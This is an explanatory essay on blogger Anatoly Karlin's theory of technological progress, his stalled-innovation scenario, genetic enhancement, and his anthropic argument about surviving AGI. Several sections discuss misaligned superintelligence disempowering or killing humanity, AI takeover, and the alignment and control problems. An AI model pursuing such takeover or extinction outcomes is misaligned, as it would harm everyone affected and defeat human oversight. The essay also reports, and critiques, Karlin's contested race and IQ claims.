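# Anatoly Karlin on AGI timelines and the risk from AI

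## Who is Anatoly Karlin, and what do they think drives technological progress?

Anatoly Karlin is a Russian blogger who has written since 2008 on world politics, demography, intelligence and transhumanism, the project of using technology to extend human physical and mental abilities beyond their present limits. Karlin studied political economy at the University of California, Berkeley, and in their early writing defended Russia against Western press coverage. Al Jazeera published several of their opinion pieces, including one arguing that Russian election results, despite fraud, broadly matched what voters wanted. Its contributor page lists their blog as Da Russophile. Karlin also wrote as Sublime Oblivion, and was using that name when the site Siberian Light interviewed them in December 2009, as Global Voices (2009) noted. The blog still had that name in July 2011, when Global Voices' *Russia*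 (2011) picked up a post dismissing reports of a new wave of Russian emigration.

From January 2015 Karlin wrote a column, much of it about race and intelligence, for The Unz Review, an American web magazine with many far-right contributors. Polygraph.info, a US government-funded fact-checking site, called Karlin a "Russian white nationalist blogger", a label Karlin rejected in favor of "Russian nationalist". After attending an alt-right demonstration in Berkeley, they wrote that they supported "about 70%" of the movement's positions, and in 2015 they argued that transhumanist technologies suited its agenda. *Anatoly Karlin*, a hostile 2021 RationalWiki article, reproduces Polygraph.info's description and Karlin's own words.

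Karlin's politics changed after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. In *Anatoly Karlin*, an interview online by January 2025, the writer and podcaster Razib Khan says that Karlin first cheered the invasion, then came to see it as folly, and later endorsed Kamala Harris. Khan says that Karlin reversed many views but remained committed to transhumanism. Khan does not say whether the claims about race and intelligence were among the views Karlin dropped. Karlin now publishes on Substack. Reletter's directory entry, *Anatoly Karlin's Blog*, lists two co-authors and gives Karlin's stated aim as accelerating the enhancement of human intelligence.

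Karlin and their opponents repeatedly use four terms when writing about AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A superintelligence is a machine or biological intellect that far exceeds the most capable humans in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. The AI doom argument is that superintelligent AI, if anyone builds it, will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity. *The Problem*, a statement of the argument for governments and voters, gives two of its main premises: that machines are not limited to human levels of ability, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous.

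### Apollo's Ascent

Karlin published a general theory of technological progress, called Apollo's Ascent, in 2015. The theory is about people, but it also bears on AGI. If progress depends on the supply of able minds, then machines that think would add to that supply, and a world without them would have to rely on births, schools and perhaps genetic enhancement. Karlin calls a future in which the supply runs short the Age of Malthusian Industrialism.

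Mark Spahn (2015), in *I'm not smart enough to understand this article on IQ*, copied several passages of Karlin's "Introduction to Apollo's Ascent" to an online discussion group on 18 November. In them Karlin argues from historical examples and a list of IQ thresholds, without an equation. Karlin thinks technological progress depends on "elite mindpower", roughly the number of people who are both clever enough and educated enough to solve unsolved problems. A larger population contains more of these people. Literacy determines how many can build on what earlier generations wrote down. The average and spread of intelligence determine the share of people who reach any given threshold. The threshold for solving new problems rises over time because people solve the easier ones first.

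Karlin uses mathematics as an example of the rising bar. For each stage of the subject, they give a "guesstimate" of two IQs, one needed to master the material once somebody has worked it out and a higher one needed to discover it. The last column below, which is not Karlin's, shows how large a population with an average IQ of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 would need to be, on a normal curve, to contain one person at the discovery level.

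| Stage of mathematics | IQ to master | IQ to discover | People per potential discoverer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing that Pythagoras's theorem is true (ancient Egypt) | 90 | 120 | 11 |
| Proving the theorem (early ancient Greece) | 100 | 130 | 44 |
| Renaissance mathematics (about 1550) | 110 | 140 | 261 |
| Differential calculus (from about 1650) | 120 | 150 | 2,330 |
| Mathematics of the 1950s | 130 | 160 | 31,600 |
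| Proof of the Poincaré conjecture (2003) | 140 | 170 | 653,000 |
| Inter-universal Teichmüller theory | 150 | 180 | 20.7 million |

The thresholds rise in equal steps of ten points, but each step cuts the share of people who clear them by a larger factor. Potential discoverers become six times rarer between the proof of Pythagoras's theorem and Renaissance mathematics, and about 21 times rarer between the mathematics of the 1950s and the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of three-dimensional spaces. The world's population grew only about two and a half times over that half-century. If Karlin's numbers were right, more schooling or a higher average would have had to make up the difference, or discovery would have slowed.

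The numbers are open to doubt. The gap between mastery and discovery is exactly 30 points in every row, which looks more like a rule of thumb than separate estimates. No IQ test results exist for Greek geometers. The bottom rows also assume that IQ follows a normal curve more than four standard deviations from the average, where there are too few people to check.

The last row refers to the Japanese mathematician Shinichi Mochizuki, who in August 2012 posted four papers, totaling 512 pages, that claimed to prove a famous conjecture in number theory. Karlin wrote in 2015 that Mochizuki was so far ahead of everyone else in the field that nobody could tell whether Mochizuki was "a universal genius or a lunatic". Spahn calculated that with an IQ threshold of 180, about 338 people in a world of seven billion could have produced the theory, and took this to explain why so few could check it. But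 checking requires mastery, which Karlin put at 150, and by the same arithmetic about three million people reach that level, though few of them are number theorists. A simpler explanation is how Mochizuki presented the work, since presentation can make a proof impenetrable to readers of any IQ. According to an article Spahn quotes in the same post, Mochizuki waited for a response without sending the work to a leading journal or announcing it on a forum.

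Karlin's historical cases concern the other inputs. China was one of the most schooled societies of the past, but Karlin argues that its literacy was often narrow. Karlin gives the example of a fishmonger's son who knew the characters for different fish but could read little else, at a time when ordinary people in England had begun to buy pamphlets on improving at their trades. Karlin concludes that the Chinese script "surely hampered" the creativity of East Asia, and suggests in passing that the script may have arisen for genetic reasons, but the passage offers no evidence for this.

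Contact between thinkers also matters. Karlin notes that European and Japanese mathematicians in the 18th century solved many of the same problems without knowing of each other, so each of those advances took twice the talent. He thinks the world became intellectually connected after 1800, and from then on it makes sense to add up able people across countries.

### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the inputs combine. It is an illustration, with invented countries, and uses none of Karlin's data. Let P be a country's population, l the share who are literate, m the average IQ, s the standard deviation and T the threshold for useful discovery. If literacy is unrelated to ability, the number of usable minds is

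N = P × l × (share of a normal curve lying above (T − m) / s).

Two hypothetical countries each have 100 million people, full literacy, an IQ standard deviation of 15 and a threshold of 130. In the first, the average IQ is 100, so the threshold is two standard deviations above average and about 2.3% of people, or 2.3 million, clear it. In the second, the average is 105 and about 4.8%, or 4.8 million, clear it. Raising the average IQ by five points therefore increases the number slightly more than doubling the population would. If literacy in the second country were halved, the number of literate people above the threshold would fall to 2.4 million, almost the same as in the first.

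At a threshold of 160, Karlin's guess for the mathematics of the 1950s, and with full literacy, the first country has about 3,200 people above the threshold and the second about 12,300. The second country's advantage has grown from two to one to almost four to one. The theory's most distinctive prediction is that as problems get harder, small differences in average ability lead to large differences in discovery, so populous, literate, high-scoring countries get further ahead of the rest. This is also why Karlin thought genetic enhancement could matter so much. They wrote that if a tenth of a country like China adopted it, the effects might come to rival the Renaissance.

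### The quality of national IQ data

The same arithmetic makes the theory very sensitive to bad data. Most comparisons of national intelligence go back to the psychologist Richard Lynn, whose work Karlin used. In 2002 Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen published scores for 185 countries, but they had test results for only 81 and estimated the rest. Critics object that many of the test samples were small or unrepresentative, and that a test written for schoolchildren in one culture may not measure the same thing in another.

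Lynn's average for sub-Saharan Africa was 70. If the true figure were 80, the share of people above a threshold of 130 would rise from about one in 31,600 to one in 2,330, nearly fourteen times as many. An error of ten points is well within what critics of the data allege. It would make almost any conclusion about where the world's potential discoverers live unreliable, so the theory could be broadly right but still useless for ranking countries.

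Test scores also change over time. The statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in a book review that test-makers periodically reset the average to 100, which hides a steady rise in the number of questions people answer correctly. This rise, known as the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn, has reached six or seven points a decade in some countries and on some tests. Karlin's thresholds assume that an IQ of 130 meant the same thing in ancient Greece as in 1950, which is not obvious given this rise.

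The Flynn effect is also a test of the theory. If a population's average IQ rises by 15 points, the share scoring above 145 on the old scale grows about seventeenfold. Several countries have had gains of that size without a visible surge in the number of geniuses. A defender could answer that the problems grew harder at the same time and absorbed the extra talent. Or the gains may be in skills that raise test scores but aren't needed for discovery, in which case score differences between countries could also reflect such skills.

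The cause of the differences is a separate dispute. In a comment quoted in the RationalWiki article, Karlin attributed them roughly half to race and half to culture. Most geneticists and psychologists reject the racial half. Apollo's Ascent does not depend on it, because the number of people above a threshold is the same whatever the cause. The cause does matter for policy, because if poor schooling, disease and bad nutrition hold scores down, ordinary development would increase the number of able people.

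### Institutions and instruments

North and South Korea had one population until 1945. Both countries teach nearly everyone to read, and nobody has shown that one began with abler people than the other, yet South Korea is now among the world's leading producers of technology and North Korea is not. Their different governments and economies explain the gap, and neither government nor economy is among the inputs of Apollo's Ascent. Karlin's theory accounts for institutions to some extent through literacy, which schools produce, but people who can read may still lack laboratories, a patent office and permission to disagree with the authorities. The passages that Spahn copied contain no reply from Karlin to this objection or to the others here.

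Karlin also leaves out equipment. The economic historian Joel Mokyr (2018) argues that better instruments, such as Galileo's telescope and Hooke's microscope, made much of the 17th-century scientific revolution possible, and that better microscopes and laboratory methods later opened the way to the germ theory of disease. If so, a problem's difficulty depends partly on the instruments available. Even the most intelligent person could not have found the moons of Jupiter before the telescope, but a competent observer with one could find them in a few nights. Karlin illustrates the thresholds with mathematics, where instruments have historically mattered least, so the example favours the theory.

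Some evidence supports Karlin. Cross-country studies find that nations with higher average scores register more patents per head, although they rely on much the same disputed data, and wealth may raise scores as well as result from them. The economist Garett Jones goes further in *Hive Mind*, which argues that a nation's average IQ matters more to its people than their own. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2015) credits Jones with an intriguing hypothesis but complains of too few follow-up questions. Jones starts from the fact that the gap between rich and poor countries has persisted despite repeated expectations that the poor would catch up, so a temporary shortage of capital cannot fully explain it. That helps Karlin against critics who attribute everything to money. It helps less with his claim about invention, because a country can grow rich by using others' discoveries, and Jones's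 claim is about average people while Karlin's is about exceptional ones.

### The overlap with growth economics

The best-supported part of Apollo's Ascent is the idea that population and technology increase each other, which economists reached without IQ tests. Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* describes a model in which better farming supports more people, and more people means more inventors. The economist Michael Kremer tested a model of this kind against estimates of world population over the very long run.

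Research spending provides evidence that problems get harder. *Innovation Complexity Tradeoff* (2025) cites findings by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that American spending on agricultural research had nearly doubled since 1970 and that spending on semiconductor research had risen by nearly 2,000%. Over the same period, the growth rate of productivity (output beyond what extra labour and capital account for) fell in agriculture and stayed flat in semiconductors. According to the blog Slate Star Codex, the number of researchers has grown about 25-fold since 1930, when the economy grew at roughly 2% a year. If the growth rate had risen in proportion, it would now be 50% a year, and someone who earned $30,000 in 2000 would have earned about $50 million in 2018.

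Economists often express this with an equation. Let A be the stock of ideas, L the number of researchers and c a constant. New ideas per year are c × L × A^φ, where φ (phi) measures how far existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c × L / A^(1−φ). If φ is below 1, the denominator grows as ideas accumulate, so L must keep growing to hold the rate steady. When researchers are a fixed share of a population that grows at rate n, the long-run growth rate of ideas is n / (1 − φ). With φ at one half and population growing by 1% a year, ideas grow by 2% a year. When population stops growing, the growth rate of ideas gradually falls towards zero.

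Karlin in effect replaces L with the number of literate people above a threshold that rises with A. Steady population growth is enough for steady progress in the economists' model, but not in Karlin's, because each ten-point rise in the threshold requires a larger multiple of the population than the last. The multiple is about four at the first step, nine by the time of calculus, and more than thirty at the end. This gloomier conclusion depends entirely on the guessed thresholds and the far end of the normal curve. Bloom's figures show that each advance takes more research than it used to, but they do not help decide whether Karlin is right. Advances could require rarer minds, but it could also be that newcomers have more to learn first or that experiments cost more.

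AI could contribute to progress in both versions. In *What if we could automate invention?*, the economist Matt Clancy starts from the same two trends, harder problems and slower population growth, and asks what growth theory implies if AGI arrives. Machines that do research count towards L in the equation, and their number can grow even when the human population does not. In Karlin's version they would also have to meet the ability threshold, so a billion artificial researchers of ordinary ability would add nothing at the frontier, while a few thousand exceptional ones could add a great deal.

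## When does Karlin expect AGI, and what do they expect if it does not come?

Karlin's view of the future depends heavily on when machines can do research, because such machines would relieve the shortage of capable researchers. Searches found no dated AGI forecast by Karlin, so there is no estimate to score. Searches also found no full account of the Age of Malthusian Industrialism in Karlin's own words, so the steps of that scenario are partly reconstructed from Apollo's Ascent and Karlin's shorter remarks.

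In *Putin, AI, Ukraine, Crypto, the Noosphere, Futurism, and Other Stuff* (2024), Robert Wright and Karlin spent about nine minutes on whether a "bio-singularity" is near and about nine more on unipolar and multipolar AI takeovers. A bio-singularity is runaway genetic enhancement, in which each enhanced generation finds better ways to enhance the next.

Karlin's forecasts on other subjects have a mixed record. In a post quoted by RationalWiki, Karlin wrote that a straight line through the previous decade's trend suggested ice-free Arctic summers as early as 2020. In September 2020 the ice still covered about 3.7 million square kilometers, which was the second-lowest extent on record at the time, but scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free only below one million. Karlin also misjudged Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and a chapter of the 2024 conversation with Wright is titled "I underestimated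 Russia's incompetence". Karlin did better on cryptocurrency, at least by their own account. In a post listed by Reletter, they wrote that they had promoted Bitcoin at $25,500 to $30,000 and turned bearish at $120,000. Bitcoin ended 2025 below $90,000. These results are weak evidence about Karlin's AI forecasts, though the Arctic forecast shows the danger of extending a short trend in a straight line, which is also a common way to forecast AGI.

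### The Age of Malthusian Industrialism

In this scenario AGI does not arrive, innovation stalls, and population grows until it reaches the limits of industrial technology. The name refers to Thomas Robert Malthus. ACOUP's *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) traces the "Malthusian trap" to his *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). In this trap, population grows faster than the food supply. Better farming makes people richer for a while, but they have more surviving children, and the larger population consumes the gain.

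The stall in innovation follows from Apollo's Ascent, which holds that discoveries require more and more ability, until too few people can make them. Karlin also thinks that average ability is falling. In a 2015 post they wrote of "dysgenic trends", meaning that people with genes for lower intelligence have more children, and warned of "a global idiocracy".

In Karlin's model, population growth would not restart innovation, because the IQ thresholds for discovery rise too steeply. A world of 100 billion people would have 12.5 times as many people at every level of ability as a world of eight billion. But if the average IQ is 100 and the threshold is 160, that increase would offset a rise in the threshold of only about eight points. The threshold in Karlin's table for mathematics rises by ten points at each stage, so adding 92 billion people would not produce enough discoverers for even one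 more stage.

A fall of about eight points in the average, or a third of a point per decade over two and a half centuries, would also cancel the population growth. Measured scores have risen much faster than that, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Karlin's premise requires a slow genetic decline to continue after the gains from schooling, health and nutrition have run out. This is possible, but the test scores do not show it.

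In the Malthusian model, whose details Karlin may or may not accept, population growth reduces the land and resources available per person, and incomes fall until deaths rise or births fall enough to stop the growth. An industrial society would still have electricity, vaccines and antibiotics then. Medicine could make it poorer, because people would survive on incomes that would once have been too low to survive on, so incomes would have to fall further before growth stopped. People might have phones and clean water but spend most of their earnings on food.

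Apollo's Ascent suggests two ways such an age could end. Average ability could rise, through selection or genetic enhancement, until enough people passed the threshold again, or somebody could build machines that pass it. Both require some innovation, so a civilization that had completely lost the ability to innovate would remain in that age.

### Will fertility recover?

Birth rates have fallen almost everywhere, and the United Nations expects world population to peak at a little over ten billion in the 2080s. A shrinking population cannot reach a Malthusian limit, so Karlin's scenario depends on birth rates recovering.

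The usual argument for a recovery comes from evolution. People differ in how many children they want, and part of the difference passes from parents to children through genes or upbringing. Those who want large families leave more descendants, so the preference spreads. The economist Robin Hanson describes a similar scenario in *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, on Overcoming Bias. Hanson expects an innovation pause to start in about 40 years, with several centuries of economic decline. World population falls, then rises again as insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews, replace everyone else. Refusing new technology normally puts such groups at a disadvantage, but the disadvantage nearly disappears during a pause because there is little new technology to refuse.

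To estimate how long this might take, suppose that 1% of the world's eight billion people belong to high-fertility groups that grow by 2% a year, while everyone else declines by 1% a year. Total population falls to about 3.2 billion after 130 years, regains eight billion after about 230, and reaches 100 billion after 360. These figures assume that every child stays in the group. If 30% of each generation leave and adopt the habits of the majority, the groups grow by only about 0.7% a year and need around 1,000 years to reach 100 billion. The Amish have so far grown faster than in either case, doubling about every 20 years even though some of their children leave.

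There are reasons to doubt that this can continue for centuries. In *Downside of Fertility* (2025), Claudia Goldin gives a social explanation for low birth rates. She argues that men benefit more from keeping traditions and women from dropping them. When women think men are unlikely to change, some who want careers have no children and others delay, often for too long. If Goldin is right, fertility could recover without evolution, because men could change their behavior within a generation. It could also stay low for as long as this conflict over traditions lasts, and the conflict could spread to groups that now have many children.

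Karlin's prediction has little historical support. A commenter on Overcoming Bias finds it suspicious that selection for fertility did not show up during the centuries of Greek and Roman decline, yet should now be strong enough to reverse the trend. The reply in the thread is that the present situation is new. The obvious difference is reliable contraception, which makes family size depend much more on how many children people want, so selection has more to act on. This is a reasonable answer, but it also means nobody has yet seen the predicted recovery in a whole country.

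Karlin's version has a further difficulty of its own, because Malthusian industrialism needs people to run power stations, fertilizer plants and hospitals. The Amish end formal schooling at about 14 and buy much of what they need from their neighbors. If they became the majority, either they would have to educate their children differently, which might lower their birth rate, or the industrial economy would shrink and could feed fewer people.

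### Can the Earth support 100 billion people?

Karlin wrote in an undated Twitter post that humanity is "still far below the limits to growth" and offered a "guesstimate" that the planet can support 100 billion people. They have also said that Russia alone could support at least a billion, "probably several".

Growth from eight billion to 100 billion people is a 12.5-fold increase. At a steady annual growth rate r, it takes ln(12.5) / ln(1 + r) years.

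| Annual growth | Years from 8 to 100 billion |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 506 |
| 1% | 254 |
| 2% | 128 |

If the population grew 1% a year, it would reach Karlin's limit around 2280. That date is not very sensitive to the limit. If the Earth could hold only 50 billion people, growth would end after 184 years instead of 254.

Most researchers put the limit much lower. The RationalWiki article cites a 2004 review by van den Bergh and Rietveld of 94 published estimates. The median was 7.7 billion, which is below today's population, and 53% of the estimates were under ten billion. Eleven of the 94, or 12%, were 100 billion or more, so Karlin is not alone in putting it high. The spread suggests that the researchers were not all measuring the same thing. The limit depends on diet, energy, how much wilderness people want to keep, and above all technology.

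If the world had 100 billion people, its roughly 1.6 billion hectares of cropland would come to 160 square meters per person. An adult needs roughly 2,500 kilocalories a day, or about 270 kilograms of wheat a year. Growing that on 160 square meters takes a yield of nearly 17 tonnes per hectare. The world average for cereals is a little over four, and the record for a single wheat field is about 18. Every field would have to come close to the record every year, with nothing left over for animals, seed or waste. Growing two crops a year or clearing more land would lower the yield needed per harvest. So would making food in factories, but no one can yet do this cheaply on anything like the necessary scale.

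Feeding 100 billion people probably requires large advances in agriculture and energy, but the Age of Malthusian Industrialism is a period in which such advances have stopped. A population limit of 15 or 20 billion would fit better with stalled technology. The age could then begin sooner, within about a century of steady 1% growth.

### Has AI already broken the scenario's main condition?

The scenario depends on AGI not arriving. Clancy describes two opposing possibilities. Either growth slows to a halt over the next century or two, or machines take over invention and growth accelerates, perhaps without limit. The first possibility was easy to defend when Karlin published Apollo's Ascent in 2015, but it is much harder to defend now.

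Karlin estimated that discovering the 2003 proof of the Poincaré conjecture required an IQ of 170. In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional version of the conjecture, a separate and long-open question, as GeekRadar (December 2026) reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*. An IQ score means little for a machine, but if the threshold for such work is anywhere near Karlin's estimate, AI has passed it, and developers can run many copies of the model.

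Whether this is AGI depends on the definition. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports that the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. Agents still fail at most of these projects, so by the definition used here AGI has arguably not arrived. Karlin's scenario also requires the supply of frontier discoverers to run short, but in mathematics machines have begun to add to that supply before reaching AGI.

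Other forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (October 2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people with proven records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted a score of 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and models reached 94% by September.

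The Malthusian scenario could still happen if governments stopped AI development for a very long time, or if a war destroyed the chip industry. Progress in mathematics may also carry over poorly to fields where experiments take years. These conditions are narrower than the one in 2015, when it was enough for AI research to disappoint, as it had several times before.

### The race with genetic enhancement

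Karlin has favored the biological route to greater intelligence for at least a decade. In 2015 they wrote that genetic editing to raise IQs would stop the decline they feared. In the same passage they hoped that automation would redistribute resources and that longer lives would help preserve white majorities in Europe. In January 2025, according to Khan, Karlin was promoting a "Biosingularity". Karlin's preference for this route does not establish that they expected it to finish first.

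The simplest method is embryo selection. Parents using in vitro fertilization have several embryos, a laboratory reads their DNA, and a statistical predictor estimates which will score highest. The expected gain is

gain = E(n) × 15 × √(R² / 2),

where R² is the share of IQ differences in the population that the predictor explains. The division by two reflects the fact that siblings differ less than strangers. E(n) is the number of standard deviations by which the best of n random draws exceeds the average on a normal curve, about 1.54 for ten draws.

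| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the predictor explains 10% | Gain if it explains 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 points | 12 points |
| 100 | 8 points | 19 points |
| 1,000 | 11 points | 24 points |

Selecting from a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain. The quality of the predictor matters at least as much, and improving it takes genetic data and test scores from very large numbers of people.

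Karlin suggested that if a tenth of a country like China adopted methods of raising children's IQ, the effect might rival the Renaissance. If the average IQ is 100, giving a tenth of children 5 extra points raises the number who score above 160 by about 29%, while giving them 15 extra points multiplies that number by about five. A 5-point gain would be useful, and a 15-point gain could plausibly change the course of science, but present methods are much closer to 5 points.

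The physicist Stephen Hsu has argued that editing could go much further. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, and nobody has anywhere near all the favorable ones. Suppose there are 10,000 such variants, each equally common in its favorable and unfavorable form. Everyone carries two copies of each, so an average person has about 10,000 favorable copies out of 20,000. The standard deviation is √(20,000 × ¼), or about 71 copies. A person with all 20,000 favorable copies would be 10,000 / 71, or about 141, standard deviations above average. Hsu's own round figure was about 100, which would correspond to an IQ above 1,000.

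The number has no clear meaning, since no test could measure it. The argument's useful point is that intelligence could rise far above the human range, and about 71 well-chosen edits would add a full standard deviation of the genetic part of intelligence. Animal breeders have raised milk yield and chicken growth by many standard deviations, but those chickens often have weak legs and failing hearts, which suggests that selecting hard for one trait is risky. Hsu's arithmetic also assumes that genetic effects keep adding up far outside the range anyone has observed. Geneticists often know only that a variant is near the one that matters, and editing the wrong one does nothing.

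In *The Biosingularity Alignment Problem Seems Harder than AI Alignment* (2025), AI researcher Beren Millidge sets out what a full biosingularity would need. It would need in vitro gametogenesis, which means making eggs and sperm from other cells in a laboratory, because human eggs are few and are unpleasant and expensive to extract. It would also need artificial wombs, because women could not carry so many children to term. Laboratory-made gametes would also allow several rounds of selection without waiting for each generation to grow up. Technicians could select an embryo, turn its cells into eggs or sperm, and combine those to make the next round of embryos.

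Children born from the last round would still have to grow up. A child conceived in 2027 would turn 20 in about 2048 and might finish a doctorate in the mid-2050s. The large gains would come later, because neither of Millidge's two technologies is ready for human use. By comparison, AI performance on the Remote Labor Index improved from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months.

### Would enhanced humans be safer than AI?

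Some people want the biological route to superintelligence to succeed first because they think it is safer. *Biological superintelligence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that if biological superintelligence came before AGI, enhanced humans would avoid both the alignment problem (how to give a superintelligence good goals) and the control problem (how to restrain one that has bad goals). The post suggests that AI more capable than GPT-4 but short of AGI might speed up the biology, provided that progress toward AGI is slow and smooth.

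Millidge takes the opposite view, that enhanced humans would be harder to align than AI. One reason to agree is that developers can copy an AI model, test it thousands of times, inspect its internal workings and retrain it. They could do none of this to a child, who would have rights and would react to being treated as a danger. The main tool available is upbringing, which already fails with some ordinary children. Selecting hard for intelligence might also change other traits in ways nobody would notice for 20 years. And once laboratories can produce children without parents, a government could decide how many to make and who raises them.

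An enhanced human would still have a human brain and a childhood among other people, and most people brought up this way come to care about others. AI developers have no equally reliable starting point. Enhanced humans would also arrive slowly and in limited numbers at first, which would give everyone else time to notice problems. These advantages are strongest for modest enhancement, say 10 or 20 IQ points, where the results would resemble gifted people who already exist. They are much weaker for the kind of minds that Hsu describes and that the biosingularity is supposed to produce, which would be as far outside human experience as a machine.

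The condition in *Biological superintelligence* is unlikely to hold at the current pace of AI progress. Somebody would probably have to hold AI back for about 20 years for even the first enhanced adults to come before AGI.

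## How dangerous does Karlin think AGI is, and what do they want done about it?

Karlin treats extinction by AGI as a real possibility. The main source for their views on the danger is an essay they posted on 21 May 2025, under the username akarlin, to LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalist community, where many AI doom arguments began. Karlin, in *[Crosspost] Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics*, argues that if AGI is close, inherently dangerous and hard to align, people should take seriously the chance that a war or a pandemic will delay it. Searches found no percentage from Karlin for the risk of extinction, no post on an AI pause or on regulation, and no copy of their "Katechon" writing on the simulation hypothesis.

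The essay's percentages are for the risk of war. Karlin puts the chance of a war between the United States and China by 2050 at probably above 10% but below 50%, and thinks the AI race raises that chance a lot.

Anyone estimating the risk from AI would also have to state whether they assume AGI will be built. If, to use invented numbers, AGI would bring a 20% risk of extinction and has a 50% chance of arriving by some date, it contributes 10 percentage points to the overall risk. A war that halved the chance of arrival by that date would cut the contribution to 5 points, although AGI itself would be no safer. The catastrophes in Karlin's essay have this kind of effect because they delay AGI.

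### The anthropic shadow

A disaster that kills every observer leaves nobody to record it, so the historical record understates how often such disasters happen. This gap is called the anthropic shadow. Suppose a thousand planets each face a 50% chance of destruction in each of ten periods. About one will survive all ten, and its inhabitants will see no past disasters in their history, but their chance of destruction in the next period is still 50%.

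Karlin applies the idea to the future, arguing that only worlds that survive the arrival of AGI will remember their past or simulate it on computers. Karlin combines this with the strong self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if their present moment of experience were a random draw from all such moments, past, present and future. If most moments like the present one belong to the past of worlds that survive, then people alive now are probably in such a world. And if alignment is very unlikely to succeed in time, most surviving worlds may be ones where something stopped AGI first.

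The conclusion depends heavily on the starting odds. In an invented example, every surviving world later simulates each present moment 99 times, so moments like ours are 100 times as numerous there as in a world that does not survive. The table shows the odds of each outcome multiplied by the number of such moments, with the results rescaled to total 100%.

| Outcome | Alignment hard: before | After | Alignment very hard: before | After |
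|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI kills everyone | 80% | 4% | 94% | 14% |
| AGI arrives without delay and goes well | 15% | 72% | 1% | 14% |
| A catastrophe delays AGI and humanity survives | 5% | 24% | 5% | 72% |

The weighting removes most of the extinction risk in both cases, but it does not change the ratio between the two ways of surviving. A smooth arrival is still three times as likely as a catastrophe if alignment is hard, and a catastrophe is still five times as likely as a smooth arrival if alignment is very hard. So the shadow is a reason to expect a war only for someone who already thought we were more likely to be saved by a catastrophe than by successful alignment. Karlin accepts much of this, writing that if most surviving worlds took the risk and built AGI, the shadow is unlikely to show up as a catastrophe.

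The fall in extinction risk is doubtful too. The table pools moments from worlds that survive and worlds that die, which makes sense if all those worlds exist, or if one assumes that a world with more observers is more likely to be real. If only one world exists, the self-sampling rule usually implies the opposite. If the run-up to AGI contains 1% of all the moments in a world that dies, it might contain only a thousandth of 1% in a world that survives and fills up with observers. A person who finds themselves in the run-up should then think doom more likely, which is a form of the doomsday argument. Simulations would reverse this only if simulated run-ups made up more than 1% of all the moments in the surviving world. Karlin's notes cite a critique by Jessica Taylor, *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, but Karlin does not answer it and says they will treat the extension to the future as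 valid for the sake of the hypothesis.

### What simulations add

The argument also depends on simulated people counting as observers. Karlin leaves open whether they would experience anything. If they would not, the hundredfold weighting in the example disappears. In *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019) consider a milder discount that weights each mind by the energy its computation uses. Even then, a billion simulations, each a million times more efficient than a human brain, would together outweigh the original a thousand to one.

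Karlin's assumption that nobody simulates dead worlds is weaker. Turchin and colleagues note that aliens could simulate humanity whether or not humans had descendants, perhaps to estimate how common civilizations are. Aliens could also find human DNA on Earth long after humans went extinct and recreate people from it. Turchin and colleagues expect simulations of how the first AGI arose to be among the most common types, and a misaligned AI could run those after killing everyone. The future could therefore be full of observers who remember our time, and people alive now could still be doomed. Karlin writes that a takeover by misaligned superintelligence is "the part we avoid", but Karlin's argument only favors futures with conscious observers, who might be AIs.

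Being in a simulation would offer little protection anyway. Turchin and colleagues conclude that most simulations would end after modeling either the singularity (the transition to superintelligence) or a global catastrophe before it. They expect the probable types to last at most hundreds of years from now, except for simulations meant to resurrect the dead. Karlin concedes that surviving worlds would also simulate people who died, and that most people now alive could die without affecting the argument much. So even if the argument is sound, it gives an individual reader little reason to expect to survive.

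### The replies on LessWrong

Under akarlin's post, a commenter called Ape in the coat objected that the theory was magic by another name. The commenter wrote that few readers would accept that a God-given power of the soul protects civilization from extinction, yet they consider the same claim when it is put in terms of anthropics. Alexey Turchin, the lead author of the simulation paper, replied as avturchin that life on Earth has lasted four billion years despite asteroids, supervolcanoes and a changing sun. He cited a 1999 article in which A. Shcherbakov wrote that the planet had nearly frozen over four times and nearly entered a runaway greenhouse four times. Ape in the coat answered that observation selection explains this no better than divine intervention does.

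Turchin is right about the past if there are many planets. Life might die out early on most of them, and observers would find themselves on one where it survived. But the example of the thousand planets shows that this selection effect does not make good luck more likely in the future, and Karlin's argument depends on it doing so.

Turchin objected that a war would matter on Karlin's theory only if the people who lived during the delay greatly outnumbered those who lived before it. He thought this would take about 1,000 years at roughly the present level of civilization, and that five years would not be enough. A rough calculation supports him. If 117 billion people have ever been born and they lived 25 years on average, history so far contains about 2.9 trillion years of human life. A population of eight billion would add only 40 billion in five years, or 1.4%, but 8 trillion in 1,000 years.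 Turchin could imagine a world delayed that long, in which drones from small workshops keep destroying every large computing center and chip factory.

Karlin could reply that the observers who matter live after the delay, in a future where AGI went well. A short delay would then be enough if people used it to solve alignment, but Karlin doubts that people would. Karlin wrote none of the thread's five comments, so did not answer the objection there.

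### How a catastrophe might delay AGI

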